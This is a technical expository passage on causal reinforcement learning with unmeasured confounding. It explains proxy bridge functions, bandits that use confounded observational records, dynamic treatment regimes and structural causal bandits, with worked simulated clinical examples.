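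Inverting many large tables magnifies sampling error, so Tennenholtz and colleagues add a version that keeps recorded and hidden variables separate and needs tables only as large as the hidden part. They tested it on ten million patient histories from a simulated clinic, a very large sample for a problem with only four steps per history. The doctor's mood and impression of the patient were hidden, and notes served as proxies. In a typical setting, importance sampling wrongly preferred the new policy once the hidden variables had more than about 30% of the weight in the doctor's choices and the rewards, while the proxy estimates stayed accurate. They also searched for settings less favourable to their method. In one, strong confounding made the tables nearly impossible to invert and the proxy estimates erratic. In another, importance sampling was accurate despite the confounding.

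Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards instead. They solve a bridge equation for the last decision, treat the result as part of the outcome of the decision before, and repeat. They also use a second bridge function, q, which stands in for the inverse-probability weights:

E[q(Z) | w, x] = 1 / P(x | w), for every w

In the frailty example, the true weights for treated patients are 1.25 for the frail and 5 for the others, but the analyst can't tell which patients are frail. Solving for q gives 0.78 for treated patients whose letter says "frail" and 5.47 for the rest. Weighting the recoveries by these values gives 1,150 × 0.78 + 750 × 5.47 = 5,000 per 10,000 patients, or 50% again. Combining h and q gives a doubly robust estimate.

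The choice of proxies limits which policies the analyst can evaluate:

| Treatment-side proxy (Z) | Outcome-side proxy (W) | What the new policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Current observation only |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | The k most recent steps |
| A part of each observation that the new policy will never see | The rest of the observation | Everything except the withheld parts |

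Using older observations as proxies allows policies with a longer memory, but an old observation may carry little information about the present state and so be a weak proxy. The last row suits data from a study that ran extra tests, provided that the two parts of each observation are independent given the hidden state.

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, deal with actions on a continuous scale, such as a dose, and processes with no fixed end. Their bridge function satisfies a Bellman equation averaged over the previous observation and action:

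E[Q(O, W, A) − R − γV(O′, W′) | previous O and A, current O and A] = 0

Here O is the observation, A the action, R the reward and W a proxy that the action doesn't influence, and a dash marks the next step. V is the average of Q over the actions that the policy would choose. Li, Han and colleagues search for the policy with the highest estimated value. In a simulation, the learned policies were worth:

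| Method | 25 histories of 25 steps | 100 histories of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge function | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Same method, treating W as part of the state | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Same method, ignoring W | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Best of three standard algorithms, with W | 1.41 | 1.29 |

With more records, some of the methods that ignore confounding improved and others got worse, but none did as well as the bridge function. But the simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions, which real data may not. Li, Han and colleagues also studied 809 German couples over 14 survey waves, asking how often partners should share private feelings to stay satisfied. Their outcome-side proxies included household income and the division of housework. How often partners share their feelings could well affect who does the housework, which would break the second condition. They evaluated the learned policy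 with their own method, so the study can't show whether the condition failed.

### Other assumptions about structure

An instrument, such as the discount coupons in an earlier example, leads to an equation of the same form. *Double Machine Learning for Conditional Moment Restrictions* (2025) uses one method for both kinds of equation, and ordinary instrumental-variable software can run the two regressions for proxies. The assumptions differ, because an instrument must share no hidden cause with the outcome, whereas a proxy is useful because it does. An instrument that fails this requirement may therefore still serve as a treatment-side proxy. When the data include the context, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues' formulas give the effect for people with given recorded characteristics by averaging h among them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) is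 therefore too pessimistic about such cases when it says that proxies, unlike instruments, give only an average effect and so no policy that depends on context.

Wang and Blei (2019) proposed inferring the hidden variable from the pattern of many treatments that each person receives, a method called the deconfounder. *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2019) gives counterexamples to this method and suggests adding proxies instead. Critics objected in particular to its assumption that a person's treatments determine the hidden variable exactly.

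In *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024) assume that each hidden cause either stays constant for a patient, like education, or affects all patients alike at a given time, like the weather. With 1,000 patients and 50 time points, this leaves 1,050 sets of hidden values to estimate instead of 50,000.

Suppose Patient A has a symptom score of 10 on day 1 and 12 on day 2, after a treatment. Patient B, who is never treated, goes from 20 to 25. If the weather adds the same amount to both scores, A's score would have risen by 5 without the treatment. It rose by 2, so the treatment lowers the score by 3. But if doctors treated A because of an infection on day 2 that added 4 points, A's score goes from 10 to 16, and the treatment seems to raise it by 1. The estimate is wrong because it assumes that no hidden cause is specific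 to one patient and one day, as this infection is.

Yu and colleagues use a neural network, so the two kinds of hidden cause can interact in more complicated ways. Their method usually had the smallest errors in simulations that satisfied the assumption. In a simulation of tumour growth, it beat the alternatives only when the assumption held exactly. On records of about 3,700 intensive-care patients, its error in predicting the next reward and observation was 0.251, against 0.252 for a model that ignores hidden causes. That difference is well within the margin of error. Accurate prediction under the doctors' own choices also would not show that the method can predict the effects of other choices.

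### Confounders that only the old file records

Sometimes the confounder is in the records, but the new policy will not be able to use it. A hospital may have recorded patients' income, for example, but forbid a decision tool from using it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, point out that analysts often delete such variables before they begin, which creates a hidden confounder that need not exist. They keep the variable in the weights instead:

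weight = P(new policy takes the action | what it can see) / P(recorded action | everything in the file)

Suppose the file in the frailty example did record frailty, and the tool will treat everyone without seeing it. Of the 4,000 frail patients who were treated, 1,200 recovered, and each counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times. Of the 1,000 treated patients who were not frail, 700 recovered, and each counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted total is 5,000 recoveries per 10,000 patients, so the estimated recovery rate is 50%. An analyst who deletes frailty from the file first gets 38%, the raw recovery rate among treated patients.

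Even with correct weights, a tool does worse without the hidden variable than with it. Suppose half the patients are frail, and the treatment raises recovery by 20 points in those who are not frail and lowers it by 10 in those who are. Without data on frailty, the best policy is to treat everyone, for an average gain of 5 points. With that data, the tool could treat only the patients who are not frail, for an average gain of 10. Kim and colleagues estimate this loss from the old file and compare it with the cost of collecting the variable.

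One test of the method used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with 20,000 patients and five decisions each, and withheld six variables from the policy. Correcting the weights made little difference to the quality of the learned policies in this test, but it made a large difference in another simulation with stronger confounding. Knowing the disease subtype raised the policy's value by 6.05 (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), and the other five variables added almost nothing. Even when collecting the subtype carried no penalty, the procedure selected it in only 59% of runs, because it required clear evidence of a gain. The method assumes that the historical data contain every confounder, so an unrecorded one would still bias the results.

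## How does a learner that experiments gain from a diagram and old records?

A learner that chooses its own actions avoids the bias of old records, for the same reason that a randomised trial does. But in the imaginary clinic, where treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 cures 30%, it would have to give some patients the worse treatment to find out which is better. The reward a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start is called regret. If the learner chose treatments for a million patients by coin toss, half would get treatment 1, and the regret would be 500,000 × 0.1 = 50,000 recoveries.

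A learner can do much better by changing its choices as results come in. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method gives each treatment a score and always picks the highest:

score = average recovery rate so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of patients so far and n is the number who received that treatment. A treatment can score highly because it works well or because few patients have received it. For the clinic, the expected regret after T patients is provably at most about 8 ln T / 0.1, which is about 1,100 for a million patients.

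### Old records in a two-armed bandit

Suppose the clinic also has 5,000 old files. Of the 1,000 patients on treatment 0, none recovered, and of the 4,000 on treatment 1, 1,500 did. If the learner adds these files to its own results, treatment 0 starts with an average of 0 over 1,000 patients, and its score after 10,000 new patients is only √(2 × 9.21 / 1,000) = 0.14. Treatment 1 always scores above 0.3, and the score for treatment 0 would reach 0.3 only after more than 10¹⁹ patients, so the learner never tries treatment 0. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, a learner that pooled the data this way did much worse than one that ignored the records.

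If the learner ran its own trials, it would discover the problem. About 8 of the first 20 patients given treatment 0 would recover, compared with none of the 1,000 in the old records.

Bareinboim and colleagues use the records to limit the scores instead. The natural bounds give each treatment a highest possible recovery rate, and the learner lowers any score above that limit. The table compares the clinic with a variant in which treatment 1 cures only patients below 0.1 on the age scale:

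| | Clinic | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, treatment 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| True rate, treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Range from the records, treatment 0 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Range from the records, treatment 1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

In the variant, treatment 1 can never score above 0.3. The score for treatment 0 almost always stays above its true rate of 0.4, so the learner hardly ever tries treatment 1. The records alone could not have ruled out treatment 1, because they leave open the possibility that treatment 0 cures nobody. If that were true, the learner would switch to treatment 1 after about 100 patients.

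In the variant, the limit on regret falls from about 250 recoveries over 10,000 patients to 1.3 for any number of patients. In the original clinic, the limit of 0.5 is above 0.4, so it rules nothing out. In simulations, the learner with the records settled on the better treatment almost at once in the variant, and did as well as a learner without them in the original clinic.

### How many trials a sequence of decisions takes

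Dynamic treatment regimes are harder to learn because the best action may depend on the patient's whole history. Let D be the number of possible combinations of treatments and recorded states. For any learner, there are some environments in which regret after T patients grows at least in proportion to:

√(D × T)

A rough calculation explains the square root. If T patients are spread evenly over D combinations, each combination has T/D patients, so the learner can estimate its average outcome to within about √(D/T). If mistakes worsen outcomes by about that much per patient, the total loss is about T × √(D/T) = √(D × T).

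D grows very quickly with the number of stages. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, gave the example of a patient who makes 12 monthly visits and is in one of three states at each. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible histories, and a single yes-or-no treatment doubles that to about a million combinations. Bringing the average loss per patient down to 0.1 would take about 100 million patients, ignoring constants.

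*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zhang and Bareinboim) gave the first adaptive algorithm for this problem whose regret comes close to the lower limit. It also used confounded records to bound how patients' states change under treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues tested this kind of learner on simulated two-stage treatments. In one version, the records showed that an inferior policy's reward could be at most 0.628, below the best policy's 0.676, and the learner with records did much better than the one without. In another version, the limit was 0.988, and the records made no difference.

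### Dropping information that cannot matter

A causal diagram can reduce D itself. Zhang and Bareinboim (2020), in *Designing Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, begin with a procedure called Reduce, which simplifies the set of policies before the learner treats anyone:

1. Start with the last decision and list the information available for it.
2. Drop any item that d-separation shows to be independent of the outcome, given the action and the remaining information.
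3. Do the same for each earlier decision, working backwards.
4. Drop any treatment that no longer has a chain of arrows to the outcome.

Suppose doctors choose a first drug, see a test result and choose a second drug, and only the second drug affects recovery. The procedure drops the test result and the first drug from the information used for the second decision. The first drug can then no longer affect recovery, so the procedure drops that decision too. If every variable has two values, this reduces 32 possible policies to 2. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the simplest set of policies is unique, so the order of removal does not matter, and that it always includes a policy as good as the best original one.

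They also apply the procedure to a simulated lung cancer problem. Some patients have had a CT scan, but the learner cannot see the results. The learner decides whether to order a mediastinoscopy, an examination of the space between the lungs, and then whether to recommend surgery. Whether a patient had a scan affects only the doctors' later decisions, so the procedure drops it. This reduces the number of possible policies from 16,384 to 128.

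### Learning one c-factor at a time

The learner still has to find out how treatments change the patient's states, written P(s | do(x)). This distribution splits into c-factors, as in the earlier sections, and the learner can estimate each one separately:

P(s | do(x)) = Π P(s_k | the rest of its component, do(parents of the component))

The product has one term for each state S_k. The component of S_k is the set of states up to S_k that are linked to it through bidirected edges among those states.

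In Zhang and Bareinboim's two-stage example, the learner sees a first test result (S₁), chooses a treatment (X₁), sees a second result (S₂) and chooses another treatment (X₂). Hidden causes link X₁ to both results in the old records, but no arrow or bidirected edge joins the results to each other. Each result is therefore its own component:

P(s₁, s₂ | do(x₁, x₂)) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | do(x₁))

Without the diagram, the learner has to estimate the chances of each second result for every combination of first result and treatment:

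| Possible values of each test result | Numbers to learn without the diagram | Numbers to learn with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 10 | 9 + 180 = 189 | 9 + 18 = 27 |

Every patient supplies evidence about these factors, whichever policy the learner was following, because the factors do not depend on the policy. The learner estimates each factor by counting and puts a margin around the estimate. Suppose both results are yes-or-no and 5,500 patients have been split evenly between two first treatments. Zhang and Bareinboim's formula then gives a margin of 15 percentage points for the chance of a good second result. Applied separately to patients with each first result, it gives 21 points.

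The savings depend on the diagram being right. Suppose the first result does matter, so that one drug gives a good second result to 80% of patients with S₁ = 1 and 20% of the others, and a second drug does the reverse. If the two groups are equally large, a learner that relies on the diagram will get a good result in 50% of patients, however many trials it runs, while a learner that looked at S₁ could get 80%. If the diagram were right, S₁ and S₂ would be independent among patients given the same drug, so the learner can detect the mistake in its own data.

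### Planning with uncertain factors

Zhang and Bareinboim offer two ways to choose a policy for each new patient. One is OFU-DTR (OFU stands for "optimism in the face of uncertainty"), which considers every model within the margins and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. If it estimates a 60% chance of a good result with a margin of 15 points, it can plan as though the chance were 75%. If the chance really is that high, the policy is a good one, and if it is lower, the learner uses the poorer results to correct its estimate.

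PS-DTR uses posterior sampling. It starts with a probability distribution over possible models, updates it after each patient, draws one model from it at random and follows the best policy for that model. A poorly understood treatment sometimes looks best in the drawn model, so the learner sometimes tries it. Planning for one model also takes less computation than searching for the most favourable one. Zhang and Bareinboim cite a finding that planning with ranges takes at least twice as many arithmetic operations.

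OFU-DTR's regret after T patients is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

Σ 17 √(D_k × T × log(mT/δ)) + 2m √(T × log(2mT/δ))

Here m is the number of states, and the sum has one term for each state. D_k is the number of value combinations in that state's component and its parents. In the example with ten-valued test results, the largest D_k is 20, whereas a learner without the diagram faces 200 combinations. PS-DTR has a similar guarantee on average if the starting distribution is correct.

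### Narrowing the margins with old records

Records can shrink the margins further. The learner uses the confounded records to calculate a range for each factor, then considers only models that fit both these ranges and its own margins. PS-DTR does this by redrawing its model until it fits the ranges. In the regret guarantee, each factor's term becomes the smaller of its old value and T times the width of its range. If the records identify a factor exactly, the width is zero and the learner needs no trials to estimate it.

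The diagram also narrows these ranges. In the two-stage example, P(s₂ | do(x₁)) is the same for every first result, so the learner can compute a range from the records for each value of S₁ and keep only the overlap, as with Manski's three clinicians.

Alvarez and Ferrando later showed that, for short-lived hidden causes, the separate ranges combine into the narrowest possible range for a whole regime. Zhang and Bareinboim had not shown this.

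### Two medical simulations

In the lung cancer simulation, the learner treated 5,500 patients and had two million old records that omitted the CT results, the presence of metastases and the deaths from the procedures. A version of OFU-DTR that used the records found the best policy almost immediately, and the corresponding version of PS-DTR took about 500 patients. The 2019 algorithm, which had the same records but no diagram, took about 4,000. Among the learners without records, PS-DTR was fastest, followed by OFU-DTR and then the 2019 algorithm. These results are averages over 100 runs.

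The published probabilities show why the diagram made such a difference. The simulation assumes that the expected outcome of every combination of decisions and results is already known. The learner therefore knows the best use of each result, and only needs to find out whether to order the mediastinoscopy. Skipping it is worth 0.589 and ordering it is worth 0.558. The table shows the highest value that the records allow for ordering it:

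| Learner | Patients | Chance of a positive result, from the records | Highest possible value of ordering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the diagram | All | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.587 |
| Without the diagram | Had a CT scan (25%) | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.587 |
| Without the diagram | No CT scan (75%) | 0.23 to 0.66 | 0.608 |

A learner with the diagram can use the records to rule out the mediastinoscopy before the first trial, because 0.587 is below 0.589. A learner without the diagram has to experiment on three-quarters of patients to tell apart two options whose values differ by 0.03. With slightly different probabilities, both learners could have needed trials.

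The other simulation concerned shortness of breath (dyspnoea). The learner decided whether to order a chest X-ray and then whether to admit the patient to hospital. The records omitted smoking and all the diagnoses. The diagram reduced the number of quantities the learner had to estimate from 12 to 10, and two of those could be read directly from the records. OFU-DTR again beat the 2019 algorithm, both with and without records. PS-DTR learned faster than OFU-DTR when neither had records and did about as well when both had them.

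These are small tests of the algorithms and provide no medical evidence. The probabilities are illustrative. In the lung cancer model, for example, patients who never have a mediastinoscopy still get a positive result 31% of the time. The regret guarantee is also of little use at this scale. For the lung cancer problem, it limits regret to about 13,400, but a learner whose every patient had the worst outcome would have a regret of only 0.589 × 5,500, or about 3,200.

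### When the records identify the effect

When old records give only a range for an action's effect, they help most at the start, because the range stays the same width while the learner's own margins of error shrink. Records that identify the effect exactly can count as extra trials. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2021) studies two such cases in a confounded Markov decision process. In the first, the records include enough of the confounders to satisfy the backdoor criterion, though the learner cannot see them when it acts. In the second, the records omit the confounders but include an intermediate variable that allows the front-door method.

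Their algorithm, deconfounded optimistic value iteration (DOVI), adjusts the records accordingly and combines them with the new trials. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which is larger where the two sources together provide less information. Its regret is at most of the order of:

Δ × √(d³ H³ T)

Here d is the number of features that describe a state and action, H is the number of steps in each episode and T is the total number of steps taken. The factor Δ is only a logarithmic term if the records are useless, and it falls towards zero as they become more informative.

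As a simplified example, suppose the adjusted records are worth n₀ trials and the learner's loss on trial n is proportional to 1/√(n₀ + n). Over 10,000 trials, the losses add up to about 200 when n₀ = 0, 83 when n₀ = 10,000 and 10 when n₀ is a million.

Wang and colleagues point out that the 2019 algorithm needs weaker assumptions but has the same regret as a learner without records once T becomes very large. They compare worst-case guarantees, however. When the range from the records rules out an inferior option entirely, as in the variant clinic, the reduction in regret is permanent.

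### Learning in one population and acting in another

All these methods assume that the old records and the new patients come from the same population. The capped UCB learner is especially vulnerable when this is false, because trial results can never override the limit from the records. Suppose the records come from the variant clinic, but treatment 1 would cure 60% of the new patients and treatment 0 only 40%. The learner will cap the score of treatment 1 at 0.3 and keep giving treatment 0, just as the pooling learner kept giving the wrong treatment.

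Analysts can mark where two populations may differ on a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with an extra arrow into each variable whose mechanism may not be the same in both. An effect can be carried over if some set of recorded variables Z separates those extra arrows from the outcome once the action has been set. The effect within each group z is then the same in both populations, and the analyst only needs to change the weights:

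P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The asterisk marks the new population. Suppose a trial at one hospital finds that drug A cures 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones, while drug B cures 40% of both. If 70% of that hospital's patients are younger, A cures 48% overall and is the better drug to give everyone. At a hospital where only 30% are younger, A cures 32% and B is better. If the hospitals also differ in nursing care that affects recovery, this calculation is not valid.

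Hidden confounding also prevents the source records from giving the effect directly. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) combines selection diagrams with instruments and proxies, and can take different parts of the answer from different sources.

The earlier frailty example shows how this can work with proxies. The bridge function for treated patients was 0.75 for a normal grip and 0.25 for a weak one, and averaging it gave a 50% recovery rate at a hospital where half the patients were frail. Suppose 80% of patients at a second hospital are frail. Nobody has recorded frailty or treated anyone there, but a survey finds that 74% have a weak grip. Averaging the bridge function over these patients gives a predicted recovery rate of 0.26 × 0.75 + 0.74 × 0.25 = 38%, which is correct because the treatment cures 30% of frail patients and 70%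 of the others. The method works only if frailty affects grip and recovery in the same way at both hospitals.

The 2026 paper's learners cannot experiment in the new population, so they plan pessimistically. They put a confidence set around the estimated bridge functions and choose the policy with the best worst case over that set. A learner that experiments can instead be optimistic, because its next trials will correct an inflated estimate. For contextual bandits with simple linear models, the loss from using finite records shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many records. For sequences of decisions, the guarantee also requires random changes in the state to follow a normal distribution.

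The paper also cites work by Gong and Zhang (2025), who calculate ranges that allow for differences between datasets and use them to speed up a bandit learner. In the variant clinic, such an allowance raises the limit for treatment 1. If at least 90% of the new patients are like those in the records and nothing is known about the rest, the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, so the learner can still rule out treatment 1 if treatment 0 cures 40%. If only 80% are like those in the records, the limit is 0.44, and the learner has to try both treatments.

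## Which variables are worth intervening on?

The learners in the previous section knew which variables they would set and only had to find good values for them. Often a learner must also choose which variables to set. A hospital that wants more patients to recover could change its order forms, choose the drugs itself, or do both. When there is a hidden confounder, controlling as much as possible can make a bad result unavoidable, even though it seems safest.

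### When controlling more does worse

Suppose two infections are equally common, and each of two drugs cures one of them. Doctors recognise the infection (U) but don't record it, and they order a drug (X) on a printed form (Z). The old form, Z = 0, has the drugs' names the wrong way round, so every patient gets the wrong drug. The new form, Z = 1, has them right. With ⊕ as before, this gives:

X = Z ⊕ U

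Y = X ⊕ U

The diagram is Z → X → Y with X ↔ Y. Substituting X = Z ⊕ U into Y = X ⊕ U gives Y = Z ⊕ U ⊕ U = Z, so everyone recovers with the new form and nobody with the old one. If the hospital chooses the drug itself, it cuts the link between infection and drug, so Y = x ⊕ U.

| What the hospital sets | Best recovery rate |
|---|---|
| The form | 100% |
| The drug | 50% |
| Both | 50% |
| Nothing (both forms equally common) | 50% |

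Setting both the drug and the form is no better than setting the drug alone, because the form has no effect once the drug is fixed. A learner that always sets both will cure half its patients, no matter how many trials it runs.

Park and Lee use these equations to introduce structural causal bandits, which Lee and Bareinboim proposed in *Structural Causal Bandits* (2018). Each action sets some of the variables, possibly none, to chosen values. The learner knows the causal diagram but not the equations. With two yes-or-no variables, there are 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 actions.

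### Actions that the diagram rules out

Two arguments reduce the nine actions to four. The first removes four actions, because setting both variables always gives the same result as setting the drug alone. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset of it gives the same average reward in every model with the same diagram. A set is minimal exactly when each variable in it has a chain of arrows to Y that avoids the others. Here the minimal sets are the empty set, {Z} and {X}.

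Second, choosing the better form is at least as good as not intervening. No hidden cause links the form to recovery, so the recovery rate without intervention is an average of the rates under the two forms, and an average can't exceed the larger rate.

That leaves {Z} and {X}, the possibly-optimal minimal intervention sets. A minimal set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model with that diagram, its best setting does better than the best setting of every other minimal set. {Z} is best under the equations above. But if drug 1 cured both infections and drug 0 cured neither, so that Y = X, choosing drug 1 would cure everyone, while choosing either form would cure half. The learner therefore has to try both kinds of action.

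The candidates depend on where the hidden causes are. For Z → X → Y they are:

| Hidden causes | Sets that could be best |
|---|---|
| None | {X} |
| X ↔ Y | {Z}, {X} |
| Z ↔ Y | nothing, {X} |
| X ↔ Y and Z ↔ Y | nothing, {Z}, {X} |

Doing nothing can be best when Z ↔ Y is present. Let U be a fair coin, with Z = 1 − U, X = Z and Y = X ⊕ U. Without intervention, Y is always 1, but setting either X or Z lowers its mean to one half. Lee and Bareinboim prove that if no hidden cause links Y to any of its ancestors, only the set of all Y's parents can be optimal. With such hidden causes, that set can still be optimal, but other sets may be too.

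### Finding the candidates

The procedure works on the diagram alone:

1. Keep only Y and its ancestors.
2. Start a territory that contains just Y.
3. Add every variable that a path of bidirected edges connects to the territory, and every descendant of the territory's members. Repeat until nothing more joins.
4. Take the border, which consists of all parents of the territory that lie outside it.

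The border is always a possibly-optimal set. Any other set is possibly optimal exactly when erasing all edges into its variables and finding the border again gives that same set.

The border matters because no hidden cause links the territory to anything outside it. If nobody sets the border variables, their values vary, but each combination gives the same average outcome as it would if someone had set it. The overall average therefore can't exceed the average for the best combination. Variables inside the territory may respond usefully to hidden causes, as the doctors' drug choices did, and setting them would stop that.

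For the order forms, the territory starts at Y and includes X because of the edge X ↔ Y, so its border is {Z}. If we erase the edges into X, only Y remains in the territory, and the border becomes {X}. Erasing the edges into both Z and X also gives the border {X}, so setting both is not a candidate.

Lee and Bareinboim also work through a diagram with five variables besides the reward:

S → W → Y, T → X → Y, Z → X, T → Y, W ↔ X, Z ↔ Y

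The territory includes Z because Z shares a hidden cause with Y (Z ↔ Y), X because it is a descendant of Z, and W because it shares a hidden cause with X (W ↔ X). The variables in the territory have two parents outside it, S and T.

| Edges erased into | Territory | Border |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Y, Z, X, W | {S, T} |
| W | Y, Z, X | {T, W} |
| X | Y | {T, W, X} |
| Z | Y | {T, W, X} |

These three sets are the only candidates. If every variable has two values, they allow 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 actions, compared with 3⁵ = 243 when the learner may set any variables to any values. Lee and Bareinboim's algorithm finds these three sets by examining only the four diagrams in the table, whereas a naive search would test all 32 sets of variables.

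### What the reduction saves

Lee and Bareinboim simulated both diagrams with Thompson sampling, a version of the posterior sampling described in the previous section. The regret figures are averages over 300 runs:

| | Possibly-optimal sets | Minimal sets | Every set | All variables at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z → X → Y, X ↔ Y: actions | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Regret after 1,000 rounds | 16.1 | 21.4 | 42.9 | 272.1 |
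| Larger diagram: actions | 16 | 75 | 243 | 32 |
| Regret after 10,000 rounds | 91.4 | 472.4 | 1,469.0 | 2,784.8 |

Regret is roughly proportional to the number of inferior actions. In the larger diagram, trying every set of variables involves 242 actions besides an optimal one, compared with 15 when trying only the possibly-optimal sets. Trying every set therefore involves 16 times as many of these actions, and its regret is also 16 times as large.

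The learner that set every variable at once never found an optimal action. In the simulated equations for the larger diagram, the hidden causes cancel out when W, X and Z are left alone. Setting S = 0 then gives a reward 80% of the time, whereas the best setting of all five variables gives one about 54% of the time. Lee and Bareinboim built the equations from exclusive-ors, which make this cancellation almost perfect, so controlling too many variables may do less harm in other systems. Setting fewer variables also helped in a simulation without hidden confounders, where setting only the reward's two parents cut the number of actions from 16 to 4 and, with a different learner, cut regret from 12 to 3.

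The method requires a correct diagram, but not the equations or the strength of the hidden causes. If the hospital overlooked X ↔ Y, the procedure would return only {X}, and the learner would forever compare two drugs that each have a 50% recovery rate. Old records could expose the mistake. Without that edge, form and recovery would be independent among patients on the same drug, but in the records everyone with the new form recovers and nobody with the old one does. An unnecessary edge is less harmful. A model without that influence still fits the larger diagram, so the candidates still include an optimal action, and the learner only wastes some trials on the others.

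### When the diagram is only partly known

Data often narrow the causal diagram down only to a class of possible graphs, which algorithms such as Fast Causal Inference summarise as a partial ancestral graph. Park and Lee extend the method to this case by keeping every set of variables that is possibly optimal to intervene on in at least one graph in the class.

Suppose exercise (A) and sleep (B) are each associated with mood (Y), and are independent of each other among people in the same mood. Then they can't both influence mood, because otherwise mood would be a collider, and exercise and sleep would be dependent among people in the same mood. So setting both is never worthwhile, and the learner needs only 5 of the 9 actions: do nothing, set A to one of its two values, or do the same for B.

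Park and Lee tested the extension on six simulated systems, each for 50,000 rounds. In a ten-variable system, the method kept 54 of 19,683 actions, which cut the regret of Thompson sampling from 4,930 to 31. In a six-variable system, it kept 89 of 243 actions, and regret fell only from 970 to 625. The learners received the correct class of graphs, so these results don't reflect the errors that independence tests make on real samples. The figures replace those in an earlier paper, and Park and Lee disprove one of that paper's theorems with a counterexample.

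### Variables that nobody can set

In *Structural Causal Bandits with Non-manipulable Variables*, Lee and Bareinboim (2018) studied the case where the learner can measure some variables but not set them. Park and Lee show how listing the possibly optimal sets and removing those that contain such a variable can fail.

Let diet (X₁) influence cholesterol (X₂), which influences health (Y), and let a hidden cause influence diet and health:

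X₁ → X₂ → Y, X₁ ↔ Y

The possibly-optimal sets are the empty set (doing nothing) and {X₂} (setting cholesterol). Nobody can set cholesterol directly, but crossing out {X₂} leaves only doing nothing, which can be worse than changing the diet. In Park and Lee's numerical version, doing nothing gives a good outcome 43.75% of the time, the better diet 52.5%, and the better cholesterol level 55%. Changing the diet was excluded only because setting cholesterol was always at least as good.

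The correct approach is to remove X₂ by latent projection before running the procedure. This leaves the edges X₁ → Y and X₁ ↔ Y, so the candidate sets to intervene on are the empty set and {X₁}.

### Using experiments from elsewhere

The diagram rules out actions that could not be best under any equations consistent with it. Data from other populations can rule out more. To calculate a range for each action's reward, Park and Lee split the reward into c-factors and take each factor from a population that shares the relevant mechanisms. Where no population determines a factor, they use the natural bounds.

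In one of their examples, B influences A, both influence Y, and A ↔ Y. Say that B is a choice between two drugs, A is physiotherapy, and Y is recovery. Another hospital has assigned the drugs at random but let its doctors decide on physiotherapy, and their habits may differ from those at the new hospital. The trial found:

| Drug | Physiotherapy | Share of that drug's patients | Recovered | Range if the new hospital sets both |
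|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 83.25% | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 0 | No | 16.75% | 100% | 17% to 100% |
| 1 | Yes | 49.75% | 59% | 29% to 80% |
| 1 | No | 50.25% | 59% | 30% to 79% |

Drug 0 with physiotherapy cures at least 83% of patients, more than drug 1 can with or without physiotherapy. The new hospital can therefore drop both drug 1 combinations before its first trial. It still has to consider setting only the drug, because the result would depend on its own doctors' habits, and the method gives no useful range for that result.

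An experiment that the learner can't repeat may still help, because being able to set more variables never lowers the best achievable reward. In another example, the learner can't set two of the variables, A and C. A trial elsewhere sets C and only records A, but no hidden cause influences A, so the trial also shows what setting both would achieve. The best reward with that extra control would be 0.77, so the learner can lower the upper limit for one of its own actions from 0.81 to 0.77. Park and Lee's learner caps its scores at these limits, like the capped learner in the previous section, and is equally vulnerable if the analyst wrongly assumes that two populations share a mechanism.

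Park and Lee point out that data from an excluded action may still help to estimate the rewards of the remaining actions.

### Choosing what to observe as well

So far each action has set variables to constants, but a decision-maker can also set a variable based on an observation. Suppose the hospital in the first example can buy a rapid test that identifies the infection correctly 90% of the time. Prescribing by the test would cure 90% of patients. If the doctors are always right, the hospital should still switch to the new form instead. If they are right only 80% of the time, the new form cures 80% of patients, so prescribing by the test is better.

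*Online Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Policy Scopes* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies learners that must choose which variables to intervene on. A policy scope lists the variables a policy sets and the variables used to decide the value of each one. A mixed policy space contains policies with several different scopes. In the paper's example, a doctor who knows the condition of a patient with alcohol use disorder can prescribe medication, a behavioural therapy that changes the patient's social environment, or both.

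If the condition has ten possible values and each treatment is a yes-or-no choice, there are 2¹⁰ rules for medication alone, 2¹⁰ for therapy alone and 2²⁰ for the combination, or 1,050,624 in all. A bandit learner that treated each rule as a separate action would need an enormous number of patients. Zhang and Bareinboim's algorithm learns c-factors instead, as in the previous section. The c-factor for the patient's condition and social environment is the same for all three scopes, so data from patients on medication alone also help predict the results of therapy. If the environment and the outcome also have two values each, the five variables have only 160 combinations of values, so no table the learner has to fill in can have more than 160 entries.

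The algorithm plans for the most favourable model, as OFU-DTR does. Searching through models is difficult because a hidden variable could take any number of values, but Zhang and Bareinboim prove that a limited number is enough. If all five recorded variables in the alcohol example have two values, 8 values are enough for one hidden variable and 64 for the other.

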